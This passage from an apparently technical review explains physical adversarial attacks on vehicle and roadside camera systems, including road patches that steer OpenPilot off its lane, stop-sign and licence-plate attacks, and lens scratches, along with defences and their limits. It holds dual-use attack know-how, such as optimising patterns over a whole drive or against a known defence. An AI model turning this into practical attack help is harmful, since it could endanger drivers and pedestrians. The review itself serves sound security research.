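Here d is the distance ahead, and left(d) and right(d) are the sideways positions of the two detected lane lines. On a straight road with lines 1.8 metres to either side of the car, the path runs straight ahead, at 0. If the patch makes the network place both lines half a metre too far left at a distance of 25 metres, the path bends left by 2 centimetres per metre, and the car steers left. The optimiser increases this slope at every point along the path and in every frame.

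### Success on recorded drives

The tests used 40 short recordings of real drives, half on highways and half on local roads. Each recording was tested with one attack that steered the car left and one that steered it right. An attack succeeded if the simulated car reached the edge of its lane within 2.5 seconds, which Sato and colleagues took as a driver's average reaction time. On a highway lane 3.6 metres wide, a car that is 2.13 metres wide with its mirrors has to move (3.6 − 2.13)/2 = 0.735 metres from the centre to reach the edge.

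The attack succeeded in at least 97.5% of the 80 cases and took about 0.9 seconds on average. The patches were 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long. The table shows how the success rate depended on patch length, with two other attacks for comparison. One used the same kind of stains but optimised them over random views of a single frame, and the other drew a false white lane line on the road.

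| Length of patch | Dirty Road Patch | Stains optimised on one frame | False lane line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 metres | 66% | 0% | 3% |
| 18 metres | 83% | 9% | 14% |
| 36 metres | 100% | 50% | 54% |

Neither comparison is a true random-damage control, because both attacks were deliberate. However, random stains would presumably do no better than stains optimised on one frame to bend the path, and at 12 metres even those never succeeded. Most of the effect of the shorter patches therefore comes from optimising over the whole drive. At 36 metres, it is harder to rule out that random stains would sometimes mislead the car too.

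Sato and colleagues also attacked two older versions of OpenPilot's lane network and succeeded in at least 90% of cases with patches optimised for each. When they used a patch on a version it was not optimised for, the success rate averaged 63%.

The recorded drives contained only digital patches. To check whether a printed patch would work, the researchers built a 1:12 scale paper road and placed OpenPilot's camera in front of it. Without the patch, the software output a steering angle of 0.9 degrees to the right. With the patch, the angle was 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the 23.4 degrees predicted from the digital version. It stayed above 20 degrees in 12 kinds of lighting. This is good evidence that the pattern still works after being printed and photographed. But the camera did not move, so the test did not show that a printed patch would make a real car leave its lane.

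### Simulated crashes and a test with a real car

In a driving simulator, the attack made the car hit a concrete barrier on a highway and an oncoming truck on a local road. Sato and colleagues ran each scene ten times from each of 18 starting positions, and the car crashed every time. The patch was 70 metres long, about twice the length of the largest patches in the recorded drives.

The researchers also tested a Toyota Camry with OpenPilot on a quiet dead-end road. The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten attacked runs and in none of ten normal ones. They fed false lane positions from the simulator directly into the software instead of putting a patch on the road, so the crashes show what happens after the lane network has failed, but not that a patch can make it fail on a real drive.

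The car's other safety functions did not prevent the collisions. The lane departure warning relied on the same misled network and did not sound. The collision warning sounded in five runs, an average of 0.46 seconds before impact, and the automatic brakes never engaged. Sato and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer set the brakes to engage only when a crash is almost certain. The boxes were also smaller than the targets in standard crash tests, which may have contributed.

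### Realism against strength

Heavier damage usually fools a model more often but is more likely to attract attention. Irshad and colleagues tracked this trade-off in AdvWT with the structural similarity index, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of the damaged sign with those of the clean one.

This index is a poor measure of realism because it measures only how much the sign has changed. It would give a clean sign with one small, bright purple dot a better score than a sign covered in real rust. The human ratings are more relevant, but they cover only one setting of the attack. They don't show how often AdvWT would succeed at a strength low enough that people rated its signs as highly as real ones.

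The reported success rates are high partly because the researchers chose the maximum strength to reach a rate of about 98%. They made that choice using the test pictures, so the rates don't come from an independent test.

Sato and colleagues measured both sides of the trade-off for the Dirty Road Patch. They made three versions with stains of different brightness and showed pictures of them, and of an unstained repair patch as a control, to 100 people with driving experience. The participants imagined that the car was steering itself and said whether they would take over. The table gives the results for pictures from 2.5 seconds before the car would leave its lane, the last moment an average driver could prevent this.

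| Stains | Average change in brightness | Attack success rate | Participants who would take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint | 1.8% | 97.5% | under 15% |
| Medium | 3.3% | 100% | under 15% |
| Strong | 7.1% | 100% | under 20% |

The participants reacted to the faint and medium stains about as often as to the plain patch. Fewer than 25% would have taken over because of the strong stains, even one second before the car left its lane. The attack barely weakened as the stains became fainter, probably because the patch was so large. Reducing the patch's size weakened the attack much more. The success rate was 93.8% when the researchers covered only eight of 15 equal sections of the largest patch, and 76.3% when they covered only six.

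The plain patch is a good control for suspicion, but the participants may have been unusually trusting because the study excluded anyone who would have taken over on an undamaged road. In a 2021 workshop paper, Sato, Shen and colleagues add that online participants may not represent ordinary drivers and that a patch in several pieces could attract more attention than the single one they tested. The study also used the pictures only to test whether drivers would take control. A road worker who finds a new repair that nobody ordered has more reason to be suspicious and more time to inspect it.

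## Effects on deployed cameras and vehicles

A detector can miss a damaged sign in a test image without any effect on a car, because the car's software combines many images before it acts. Researchers can therefore measure an attack at four levels. For a stop sign, these are:

1. Error in one frame: the detector misses the sign in a single image.
2. Error across a video: the detector misses the sign so often during the approach that the software never registers it or loses it again.
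3. Failure of a product: a driver-assistance system on sale does not show the sign on the dashboard.
4. Harmful behaviour: the car drives past the stop line.

Most results on damage-like patterns concern single frames. The Dirty Road Patch caused a car to crash in simulation, but it misled a lane-keeping system, not an object detector.

### How tracking absorbs brief misses

A detector processes each frame separately, and a tracker links the detector's boxes across frames. The tracker estimates each object's position and speed, predicts where the object will appear in the next frame and searches for a box nearby. If the detector misses a cyclist for two frames, the tracker keeps the cyclist on its list and keeps updating the predicted position.

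The tracker adds an object only after several detections in a row and deletes it only after several misses in a row. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives settings of four detections and six misses for Baidu's Apollo system. At 20 frames per second, six misses take 0.3 seconds.

Suppose a detector misses a cyclist in 30% of frames, and the car's approach lasts three seconds, or 60 frames. If the misses are independent, the probability that the detector misses the cyclist in six given consecutive frames is 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%. Such a run can start at many points, so the chance of at least one in 60 frames is about 3%. The table compares this with two cases in which the detector also misses 30% of frames on average, but the misses occur together.

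| How the misses occur | Chance that the tracker loses or never registers the cyclist |
|---|---|
| Independently in each frame | 3% |
| In one block of 18 frames per approach | 100%, for 0.8 seconds |
| In every frame of 30% of approaches, and never in the others | 30%, for the whole approach |

During the block of missed detections, the tracker deletes the cyclist after the sixth miss, and it needs four new detections after the block ends to add the cyclist back. The cyclist is therefore missing from the tracker's list for 16 frames, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 11 metres.

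Damage on a lens or windscreen stays in the same part of the image, so the misses it causes tend to occur together. A roadside sign moves towards the edge of the image as the car approaches, so it may emerge from behind a smear in time. But a cyclist on a collision course may stay hidden. If the car and the cyclist both move in a straight line at constant speed, the direction from one to the other doesn't change, so the cyclist stays in the same place in the image and only grows larger. The detector may find the cyclist once they outgrow the smear, but that could be too late to brake.

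In the windscreen test and one of the scratch tests on real cameras, a detector missed a car in most or all frames. Neither study used a tracker, but a tracker could not have compensated for so many missed detections.

### Stop signs in a simulated drive

Wang and colleagues tested whether published attacks on stop signs would make a self-driving car run the sign. They printed full-size signs with three kinds of attack aimed at four detectors: YOLOv2, YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They filmed these signs and a clean one from the road at distances of 4 to 45 metres, and measured how often each detector found the sign in each distance range.

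The rest of the test took place in a driving simulator. As the car approached a stop sign at 40, 48 or 56 km/h, the software randomly discarded detections to match the measured rates. The remaining detections went to a tracker, a path planner from Apollo and control software based partly on OpenPilot.

Averaged over all distances, the attacks had success rates of 5% to 71% per frame. But the car never crossed the stop line in settings where it stopped for a clean sign. For example, at 48 km/h the car has to start braking about 15 metres before the line. Under one attack on YOLOv3, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker had registered it before the car had to start braking.

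The averages also overstate the attacks' effect. The highest, 71%, is for YOLOv2. Over the same distances, YOLOv2 missed the clean sign in an average of 66% of cases, so the attack added only about 5 percentage points. It never detected the clean sign from more than 20 metres away, and between 10 and 20 metres it detected the attacked sign slightly more often than the clean one.

The result of no violations depends on how the car brakes. In a further test with YOLOv5 at 56 km/h, one of the original attacks still failed when the car braked hard, at 6 m/s². When it braked gently, at 3.4 m/s², it ran the sign in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. The braking distance is

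distance = v² / 2a

where v is the speed and a the deceleration. This gives about 20 metres for hard braking and 36 metres for gentle braking. At 35 to 40 metres, YOLOv5 found even the clean sign in only 25% of frames, so the car might have run some clean signs too. Wang and colleagues do not report a control for this.

They then optimised the attacks again for the distances at which the car must decide whether to brake. The average violation rate rose from zero to about 70%, and with YOLOv5 at 56 km/h the car ran the sign in every run. The original attacks had failed partly because they worked best at distances that did not affect the braking decision. In simulated tests of pedestrian detection, an existing T-shirt pattern led to collisions in 47% of runs on average, and the improved version in 82%. There is again no collision rate for a pedestrian without the pattern.

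All these attacks were white-box. The simulation may also have underestimated their effect because it discarded detections at random. This makes the misses independent, and a tracker handles independent misses best. A printed sign looks much the same from one frame to the next, so real misses probably occur in longer runs.

### Tests on four production cars

Much the same team (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) then attacked the built-in sign recognition of four commercially available cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They presented the work, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, at the NDSS security symposium in February 2025. They name five models, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry, but do not disclose which four they tested.

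Because the cars' software is closed, the attacks were black-box. The researchers reproduced three published methods for hiding signs and optimised each against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs, so there were five combinations of car and sign, and 30 tests across the three methods and two research models. They ran each test three times, driving at 8 km/h on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it.

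The cars displayed the clean signs every time. Two of the 30 attacks succeeded in all three runs and the other 28 failed in all three, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. In the original papers, the average success rate for transfer between research models was 51.6%.

Those earlier rates did not predict which attacks would work on the cars. One of the two successful attacks used the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues, which had transferred in only 18.9% of cases in their own tests. The method with the highest published rate, 89.8%, never worked. Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from the same car, and the researchers informed its manufacturer. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already reported signs that consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. The later tests show that success on one car is weak evidence that an attack will work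 on others.

An attack that fails three times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, although 84 failed runs across 28 attacks are much stronger evidence of a low rate overall. The slow speed may also have helped the cars detect the sign. Covering 50 metres takes 22 seconds at 8 km/h but only about 3 seconds at 56 km/h, so the cars had far more time than usual. The tests had no control with random stickers, so it is unclear whether the affected car would also miss a stop sign with ordinary stickers or wear.

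### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues found a possible reason for the low success rate. They showed a sign to each parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had stood. Three of the four cars still had the sign and its position in memory, whereas trackers typically drop an object within three seconds.

To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work throughout the approach, because one brief detection is enough for the car to remember the sign. If the approach consists of m stretches, each long enough for a detection, and the attack succeeds in stretch i with probability fᵢ, the estimated chance of hiding the sign is

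P(hidden) = f₁ · f₂ · … · f_m

If an attack succeeds independently with probability 0.8 in each of five stretches of a car's approach to a sign, it hides the sign for the whole approach about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If it always succeeds in four stretches and never in the fifth, its average success rate is still 80%, but the car detects the sign on every approach.

Wang and colleagues applied this formula to three white-box attacks on research detectors, using printed signs filmed at up to 30 metres. They averaged over typical speeds and different assumptions about how quickly a car memorises a sign. The table names each attack after its developers.

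| Attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success against a car with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% |

When the attacks were transferred to six other research detectors, the average fell from 39.1% to 12.6%.

The formula assumes that success in one stretch is independent of success in the others. This can be badly wrong for fixed damage. If a smear hides the sign for the entire approach 80% of the time and not at all otherwise, the car misses the sign in 80% of approaches, not 33%.

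Memory has the opposite effect on false signs, because a car that briefly detects a sign that isn't there may also remember it. The chance that this happens in at least one stretch is

P(false sign) = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f_m)

If the detector has a 0.2 probability of reporting a false sign in each of five stretches of an approach, the car registers a false sign in 67% of approaches. Zhao and colleagues' method had an estimated white-box success rate of 87.6% for creating a sign and 45.1% for hiding one. Damage that occasionally produces a false sign could therefore matter more in these cars than damage that occasionally hides a real one.

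Memory cannot fully explain why the attacks failed. The only car without a memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the car that two attacks fooled had one. The cars' detectors probably also differ from the research models in ways that kept the attacks from transferring. Wang and colleagues suggest that manufacturers may adjust accuracy for particular signs or take a long time to adopt new models, but they could not inspect the software.

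### Distance, angle and light

A test under favourable conditions can make an attack look much stronger than it would be on the road. Lian and colleagues tested each pattern in their simulated benchmark under the same 7,200 combinations of object, place, weather, distance and viewing direction. The attacks lowered the detectors' average recall by up to 50% for vehicles but by less than 20% for people. Some patterns even made people easier to detect. Most attacks on vehicles had little success against the YOLO models. When the researchers removed rain, snow, fog, night scenes and distant views, several attacks on YOLOv7 became much more effective.

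Even without an attack, objects are harder to detect from farther away. In Bagley and colleagues' tests with cardboard figures, YOLOv2's confidence generally fell as the camera moved away, even when the screen was blank or showed a random pattern. The optimised patches reduced confidence further, and this extra reduction tended to shrink with distance, though with large jumps. The patches were usually most effective when seen from the front, but some still worked from 45 degrees to the side.

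In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh tested a printed patch that suppresses YOLOv3's detections in an indoor scene at different angles and brightness levels. The patch still worked when they tilted it up to 40 degrees away from the camera, but not when they rotated it more than 20 degrees in its own plane. It also stopped working when the image was overexposed, but dimmer light made little difference. A digital copy of the patch worked at every brightness they simulated.

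The gap between digital and physical tests was even larger under coloured light. At one setting of a coloured lamp, the detector's mean average precision (mAP) was 0.40 with the printed patch. It was 0.14 when Schack and colleagues simulated the same light digitally, so the digital test greatly overstated the attack's effect.

Tests on signs often use very short distances. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), four ordinary classifiers correctly read a speed limit sign with printed patches in only 6 of 16 cases. But the camera was never more than 4.6 metres away, a distance a car at 50 km/h covers in a third of a second.

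Because damage on a lens moves with the camera, a benchmark for it would need to vary where lights and objects appear in the image instead of the distance to a printed pattern.

### A licence-plate rim and patterned cars

Tests on surveillance cameras have used conspicuous patterns that do not imitate damage. *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* (Kalidasu and Ganapathy, 2026) describes an attack on fast-alpr, an open-source plate reader, using a printed rim around the plate. The software finds the plate with a YOLOv9 detector and then reads the characters with a second network. The attack was white-box and designed for one car and one plate.

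The researchers photographed the car with a phone and a drone, with and without the rim. The version meant to disrupt the reader lowered detection confidence by 17.8% on average and the number of correct reads by 49.2%. A confidence of 0.90 would fall to 0.74, still far above a typical threshold, so misread characters probably caused much of the drop in correct reads. A second version, meant to make the reader report a particular false number, succeeded in 13.8% of cases.

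Lighting also changed the effect of the disruptive rim, which reduced correct reads by 60% in full sunlight but increased them by 35% in night photographs taken with a flash. Kalidasu and Ganapathy think the rim helped the detector find the outline of the brightly reflecting plate at night. They did not test a plain or random rim, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from optimisation. They also deliberately avoided commercial systems, so the figures do not show how a deployed camera would respond.

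Demonstrations in August and September 2026 involved a commercial camera from Flock Safety, a US company whose roadside cameras read number plates and record features such as a vehicle's colour and body style. At the hacker conference Def Con, security researcher Bill Swearingen presented a Toyota Yaris covered in an AI-generated pattern. According to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota*, the camera recorded the car but apparently did not classify it as a car. Swearingen said he had run about 31 million tests beforehand, but the public demonstration was a single test.

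Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock’s Cameras* gives more detail from a video by the car channel Donut Media. The camera identified the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. It still detected the car when the pattern covered the body, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only when the team covered the windows as well. Swearingen claimed that the camera saves a photograph only if its confidence is at least 75%.

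These demonstrations show that a deployed camera can fail to register a heavily altered car. They do not provide a success rate, because there is no count of repeated passes at different speeds, distances and times of day. They also had no control with a plain wrap over the same surfaces. Covering the windows removes features that a detector may use to recognise a car, so a plain wrap might have had some of the same effect. Carscoops also mentions, without giving measurements, a clear plate sticker by the journalist Benn Jordan that confused plate-reading software but left the plate readable to people.

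### No confirmed malicious use

None of these studies and news reports documents a confirmed case of someone using a damage-like pattern to mislead a deployed camera or vehicle. The closest examples from outside research are attempts to avoid surveillance. Schappert (2026), in *Fighting Flock*, reports that people are trying methods ranging from physical barriers to AI-generated patterns against Flock's cameras. However, barriers and bright patterns don't look like natural damage, and avoiding surveillance is not necessarily malicious.

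The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because none of these works systematically searched accident or police records. A successful attack would also be hard to recognise. Kalidasu and Ganapathy point out that it may be difficult to tell whether dirt on a plate is an attack or the result of an off-road trip. To show that damage misled a camera, investigators would need the damaged part, the recording and the software version that was running. A test might then show that the damage caused the miss, but proof that someone intended it would probably have to come from other evidence, such as files from a search for harmful patterns.

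## Defences against damage-like patterns

Engineers can protect a car's object detector from damage-like patterns by inspecting the camera's optics, repairing the image before detection, training the model on damaged views, or comparing the detector's output with that of other sensors. Researchers designed most existing defences for conspicuous printed patches, and several of the assumptions behind them do not hold for damage-like patterns.

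### Finding marks on a lens

A mark on a lens or cover glass stays in the same part of the image while the scene moves behind it. Software can look for such marks by measuring the standard deviation of each pixel's brightness over many frames. A mark with opacity α multiplies this standard deviation by 1 − α, so a dot with 40% opacity would reduce it from 0.20 to 0.12.

Fainter marks take longer to detect. With N independent frames, the measured standard deviation typically has a relative error of about 1/√(2N). After 200 frames the error is 5%, small enough to notice a 40% drop. A thin crack that dims the view by 4% lowers the standard deviation by only about 4%, and reducing the error to 1% takes 5,000 frames. Frames a fraction of a second apart show nearly the same scene, so they are not independent. At one usable frame per second, the check would take about 83 minutes of driving.

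Some pixels, such as those that show the sky or the car's own bonnet, vary little even without a mark, so the software has to compare each pixel with an earlier record from the same camera. The comparison will miss any mark that was already there when the software made that record.

A soiling detector is a model that marks the parts of an image covered by dirt or water. It needs only one frame, but it depends on its training examples, so it may recognise mud and raindrops and still miss a faint coloured sticker. An attacker with a copy of the soiling detector could also test patterns on it and keep only those it misses.

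Washers and wipers remove loose dirt and water, and a second check after cleaning shows whether anything remains. A crack, a scratch or a firmly attached sticker will need a repair or a new cover. Maintenance serves the same purpose for signs and roads, since replacing a badly worn sign removes the damage whether it was natural or deliberate.

### Scratches that escape a daytime check

The scratches in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* can pass all these checks because they affect the image only when a bright light shines on them. A daytime check in diffuse light would probably miss them. At night, the streak they produce moves with the light, so a search for fixed marks would average it out along with the scene.

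A straight scratch should produce streaks along the same line in the image, wherever the lights are. Software could record bright streaks over several nights and check whether they share a line. A mechanic could look for the same effect by moving a small, bright lamp in front of the camera. The lamp would have to cover many angles, because the night-time effect occurred only over a narrow range of angles in the tests with real covers. Sunlight reflected from a passing car can also reveal the scratch by day, but this may not happen during a short check.

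He and colleagues think an effective defence probably has to inspect the optical path itself, but they leave its design to future work.

### False alarms when most marks are innocent

Suppose that 50,000 of a million cars have a visible mark on a camera. Someone made ten of these marks to mislead a detector, and 5,000, whatever their origin, seriously impair the view. The table compares a test for deliberate patterns with a test for impaired views. Assume that each test raises an alarm for 95% of the cases it should find and for 2% of the other marked cars.

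| | Deliberate pattern | Impaired view |
|---|---|---|
| Cases to find | 10 | 5,000 |
| Other marked cars | 49,990 | 45,000 |
| Correct alarms | 9.5 | 4,750 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 900 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 0.9% | 84% |

Because deliberate patterns are so rare, more than 99% of the alarms for them are false. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 2% to about 0.02%. Testing for an impaired view is far more practical. The driver needs the same cleaning or repair whether or not the pattern is deliberate, and investigators can look into intent later.

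False alarms also become frequent if software tests every frame. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022) found in *ObjectSeeker* that DetectorGuard, an earlier defence that warns of patches, raised a false alarm on 1.4% to 5.2% of clean photographs, depending on the detector and the dataset. At 20 frames per second, that would be about one false alarm every one to four seconds. Waiting for several alarms in a row would remove isolated errors, but a harmless scratch that triggers an alarm in one frame is likely to do so in the next.

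### Driving with a degraded view

False alarms matter less if the car's response is mild. It can slow down, keep a larger distance, rely more on other sensors or alert the driver to take over. Suppose dirt on the lens cuts the detector's range from 60 metres to 20. With gentle braking at 3.4 m/s² and no reaction time, the highest speed from which the car can stop in time falls from about 73 km/h to 42 km/h. The car could therefore continue at a lower speed, provided the software can estimate the detector's reduced range.

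Stopping the car whenever a camera is dirty would be safer in some situations, but then anyone could disable the car with mud.

### Repairing the image before detection

If the camera can't be cleaned, software can try to remove the pattern from the image. *DisPatch* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) does this with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The method divides the image into a checkerboard. The model redraws the white squares using the black ones as context, then the black squares using the white ones. The method then compares the new image with the original, sorts the pixels into two groups by how much they changed, and replaces only the group that changed more.

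DisPatch depends on the diffusion model, which is trained on ordinary images, not reproducing an adversarial pattern. Conspicuous patches on people lowered YOLOv3's average precision (AP) from 91.0 to 49.8, and DisPatch restored it to 90.3. With patches that resembled ordinary pictures, such as animals, it raised AP only from 70.7 to 84.0. Ma and colleagues also report that the defence worked well against attackers who knew about it.

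A damage-like pattern could be harder to remove. The model can easily continue a smooth grey smear from one square into the next, so the new image may contain the smear too, and the comparison would then show little difference. A sharp crack may be easier to detect, but the model can't reliably restore a distant cyclist whom the crack covers completely, because the image doesn't show what lies behind it.

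DisPatch took about 0.32 seconds per image on a powerful graphics card. A car at 50 km/h travels 4.4 metres in that time. Ma and colleagues recommend the method mainly for recorded video, such as surveillance footage.

### Patches that look natural

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences on 94,000 images with 94 types of patches. The table shows the average precision (AP) for detecting people with one conspicuous and two natural-looking kinds of patch. NAPGuard, PAD and SAC use an additional model to look for the patch, while NutNet looks for areas that a generative model can't reproduce well.

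| Defence | Conspicuous patch (AdvPatch) | Natural-looking patch (GNAP) | Natural-looking patch (DM-NAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9 | 73.5 | 71.2 |
| SAC | 52.4 | 73.5 | 71.4 |
| PAD | 68.4 | 83.2 | 84.6 |
| NAPGuard | 74.4 | 81.3 | 74.0 |
| NutNet | 72.3 | 80.5 | 81.3 |

The defences recovered much less AP with natural-looking patches than with the conspicuous one, and SAC recovered almost none. But the natural-looking patches also lowered AP much less to begin with. Even with NutNet, AP was still higher under the natural-looking attacks than under the conspicuous one.

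Earlier researchers thought defences missed natural-looking patches because the patches' fine detail resembled that of their surroundings. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between natural-looking patches and other patches, and concluded that the defences fail because natural-looking patches differ from the ones used in training. When they retrained NAPGuard on their more varied collection of patches, its average precision rose from 71 to 86 against DM-NAP and from 50 to 71 against a T-shirt pattern that was not in the training set.

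Patch detectors should probably train on cracks, stains and rust as well. None of the patches that Zheng and colleagues describe imitates damage. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tests patch detectors with ten styles of patch and three kinds of natural noise, but noise scattered over an image is a poor substitute for a harmless scratch. A patch detector that learns to find damage will also flag harmless damage, and erasing that damage from the image could erase an object behind it. PAD had a similar problem in physical tests, where it sometimes mistook people for patches and removed them.

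Zheng and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the defence and optimised against it. These attackers substantially weakened several defences, particularly SAC. PAD was more resistant but took about 32 seconds per image.

### How ObjectSeeker guarantees a detection

A defence with a guarantee comes with a proof that no attack of a specified kind can defeat it on certain images, even if the attacker knows exactly how it works. ObjectSeeker offers this against a single patch that hides an object. It works with any ordinary detector:

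1. The program draws 30 evenly spaced vertical lines and 30 horizontal ones across the image. Each line divides the image into two parts, so there are 120 ways to black out one part.
2. It runs the detector on the original image and on all 120 masked copies.
3. It discards a box from a masked copy if more than 60% of that box lies inside a box of the same class from the original image. The two probably show the same object.
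4. It groups similar boxes among those that remain, merges each group into one box and adds the results to the boxes from the original image.

If a patch hides a car, some masks may cover the whole patch but leave part of the car visible. The attacker can't influence those masked copies of the image, so the detector can find the visible part. The program keeps the new box because no box in the original image covers the car.

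To prove that a particular object is safe, Xiang and colleagues check every permitted patch position. For each position, they look for a mask that covers the patch and leaves the detector with a box b that satisfies

(0.6 · |b| − |part of b outside the object|) / |object| > 0

where the vertical bars stand for area. Suppose a car covers 10,000 pixels and the detector finds a box of 5,000 pixels that lies entirely on it. The result is 0.6 × 5,000/10,000 = 0.30. An attacker could try to get this box discarded by creating a false one in the original image. But the false box would have to cover more than 60% of the real one, and therefore more than 30% of the car. Either way, the output contains a box of the right class on the car.

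Xiang and colleagues tested the method on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs, at a setting where the detector found 80% of the objects in clean images. With a square patch covering 1% of the image, the guarantee held for 59% of all objects when the patch was far from the object, 47% when it was close, and 18% when it overlapped the object. Average precision on clean images fell from 94.3 to 92.9.

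The guarantee is limited, because a box on even a tiny part of the object counts as a detection. It also doesn't cover false objects or wrong distances. The 121 detector runs take a lot of computation, though Xiang and colleagues reduced the time to 40 milliseconds per image with eight graphics cards and other optimisations.

### Why a crack across the frame escapes the guarantee

Thinness alone is not a problem. Xiang and colleagues also tested rectangles 16 times as long as they were wide, and the guarantee held for about as many objects as with a square. In a 640 by 640 pixel image, such a rectangle measures 256 by 16 pixels and covers 1% of the area.

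A crack of the same area could be about 4.5 pixels wide and run from the top left corner to the bottom right. It would cross every row and column of the image, so each of the 120 masks would leave part of it visible. The guarantee would then not hold, because it requires at least one masked copy without any of the attacker's pixels. Whether the guarantee holds depends on the size of the smallest upright rectangle that contains the crack, which here is the whole image.

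Two masks could remove the diagonal crack. Blacking out the left half and the lower half would leave the upper right quarter clear, and the detector could find objects there. But testing every pair of masks would take about 7,000 runs per frame, and two masks would still not remove a star-shaped crack that reached all four corners.

When rust is spread over a road sign, any mask that covers all the rust also covers most or all of the sign, leaving the detector little or nothing to detect.

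Even without a guarantee, the crack may fail to hide any object from the detector. The proof assumes an attacker can choose the value of every pixel in the patch, which nobody can do with a crack. A guarantee that took these limits into account could cover more objects, but it would need a reliable model of what cracks can look like.

ObjectSeeker's guarantee assumes a single patch, and the defence can do harm when there are more. When Ma and colleagues put a patch on every person in an image, Faster R-CNN's AP was 51 without a defence and 18 with ObjectSeeker. Even with one patch, ObjectSeeker did less well than NutNet, which has no guarantee. In Zheng and colleagues' tests on YOLOv3, ObjectSeeker raised AP from 32 to 69, and NutNet raised it to 87.

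Newer work has improved the guarantees but has not solved the problem of cracks. *CertMask* (2025) calculates an efficient set of masks guaranteed to cover a patch, but leaves patches of unknown size to future work. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends guaranteed patch detection to images earlier methods could not handle, including some that the model gets wrong even without a patch. The method warns of an attack but does not recover the right answer.

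### Purifying damaged signs

Irshad and colleagues tested two ways to clean up pictures of adversarially damaged road signs. One compresses the picture, denoises it with a diffusion model and decompresses it. The other, DISCO, rebuilds the picture area by area and was trained on pairs of clean and damaged signs. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 classifier in percent.

| Defence | Hybrid signs, clean | Hybrid signs, attacked | German signs, clean | German signs, attacked |
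|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 3.5 | 99.7 | 0.3 |
| Diffusion | 91.7 | 52.5 | 86.4 | 48.5 |
| Local reconstruction (DISCO) | 95.7 | 39.1 | 90.0 | 47.9 |

Both methods helped considerably, but the classifier still misclassified about half or more of the attacked signs, and its accuracy on clean signs fell. On the German signs, diffusion lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points on clean pictures and raised it by 48.2 on attacked ones. If all errors count equally, diffusion is worth using only when attackers have altered more than 13.3/(13.3 + 48.2), or about 22%, of the signs. On the Hybrid signs, the threshold is about 8%. Running purification on every sign would therefore do more harm than good on ordinary roads, unless errors caused by attacks are far more dangerous than others.

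Irshad and colleagues do not describe a search that accounted for purification. An attacker who applied the same purification to each candidate pattern before testing it might find one that still disrupts the detector.

### Removing flare from scratched lenses

He and colleagues tested image processing on md4all, one of the depth models they had attacked. The table shows how much of the night-time shift towards farther distances remained after processing.

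| Processing | Purpose | Remaining shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | | +23.0% |
| Flare7K++ | flare removal | +21.5% |
| MFDNet | flare removal | +19.6% |
| Zero-DCE | brightening dark images | +22.6% |
| Retinexformer | brightening dark images | +15.9% |
| NAFNet | noise removal | +22.2% |
| CLAHE | local contrast | +16.9% |

Flare removal worked better by day, when 30% to 45% of the shift remained. The method assumes that software can distinguish a streak from real light in the scene. Flare7K++ left parts of the streak behind. MFDNet also removed headlights and a street lamp, which made the vehicle less distinct and changed its estimated distance.

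The two general enhancement methods that appear best in the table have other drawbacks. Retinexformer shifted distance estimates by 7.8% even without a scratch. CLAHE strengthened the attack in the other direction, making vehicles appear 37.8% too close instead of 32.4%. Increasing contrast can make a faint streak more visible to the model as well as to a person.

Flare removal also slows processing. The depth model alone took 14.6 milliseconds per frame (68 frames per second). Adding MFDNet raised this to about 50 milliseconds (20 frames per second), and adding Flare7K++ raised it to about 170 milliseconds (6 frames per second).

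### Training on damaged images

Adversarial training changes the model instead of the image. In each round, a program looks for the pattern that causes the largest error and adjusts the model's weights to reduce that error. If J is the cost for an image x with pattern p and weights w, training looks for the weights that minimise

average over x of [ maximum over p of J(w, x, p) ]

Finding the pattern that most harms the detector usually takes too much computation, so adversarial training uses a less harmful pattern or a random one. *IPG* (2025) notes that a patch can appear in so many places in a detector's image that generating a new patch for each training step is impractical. Scratches with only four parameters could take less computation to search, so adversarial training may suit them better than free-form patches.

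Adversarial training assumes that the patterns used in training resemble those the model will meet later. Irshad and colleagues retrained ResNet-18 with adversarial damage on half of the training images. Its accuracy on attacked signs rose from 4.6% to 50.7% on the Hybrid dataset and from 1.3% to 36.4% on the German dataset. The attack still succeeded about half of the time on the Hybrid dataset and nearly two thirds of the time on the German one. The retraining did not reduce accuracy on clean signs, whereas purification did.

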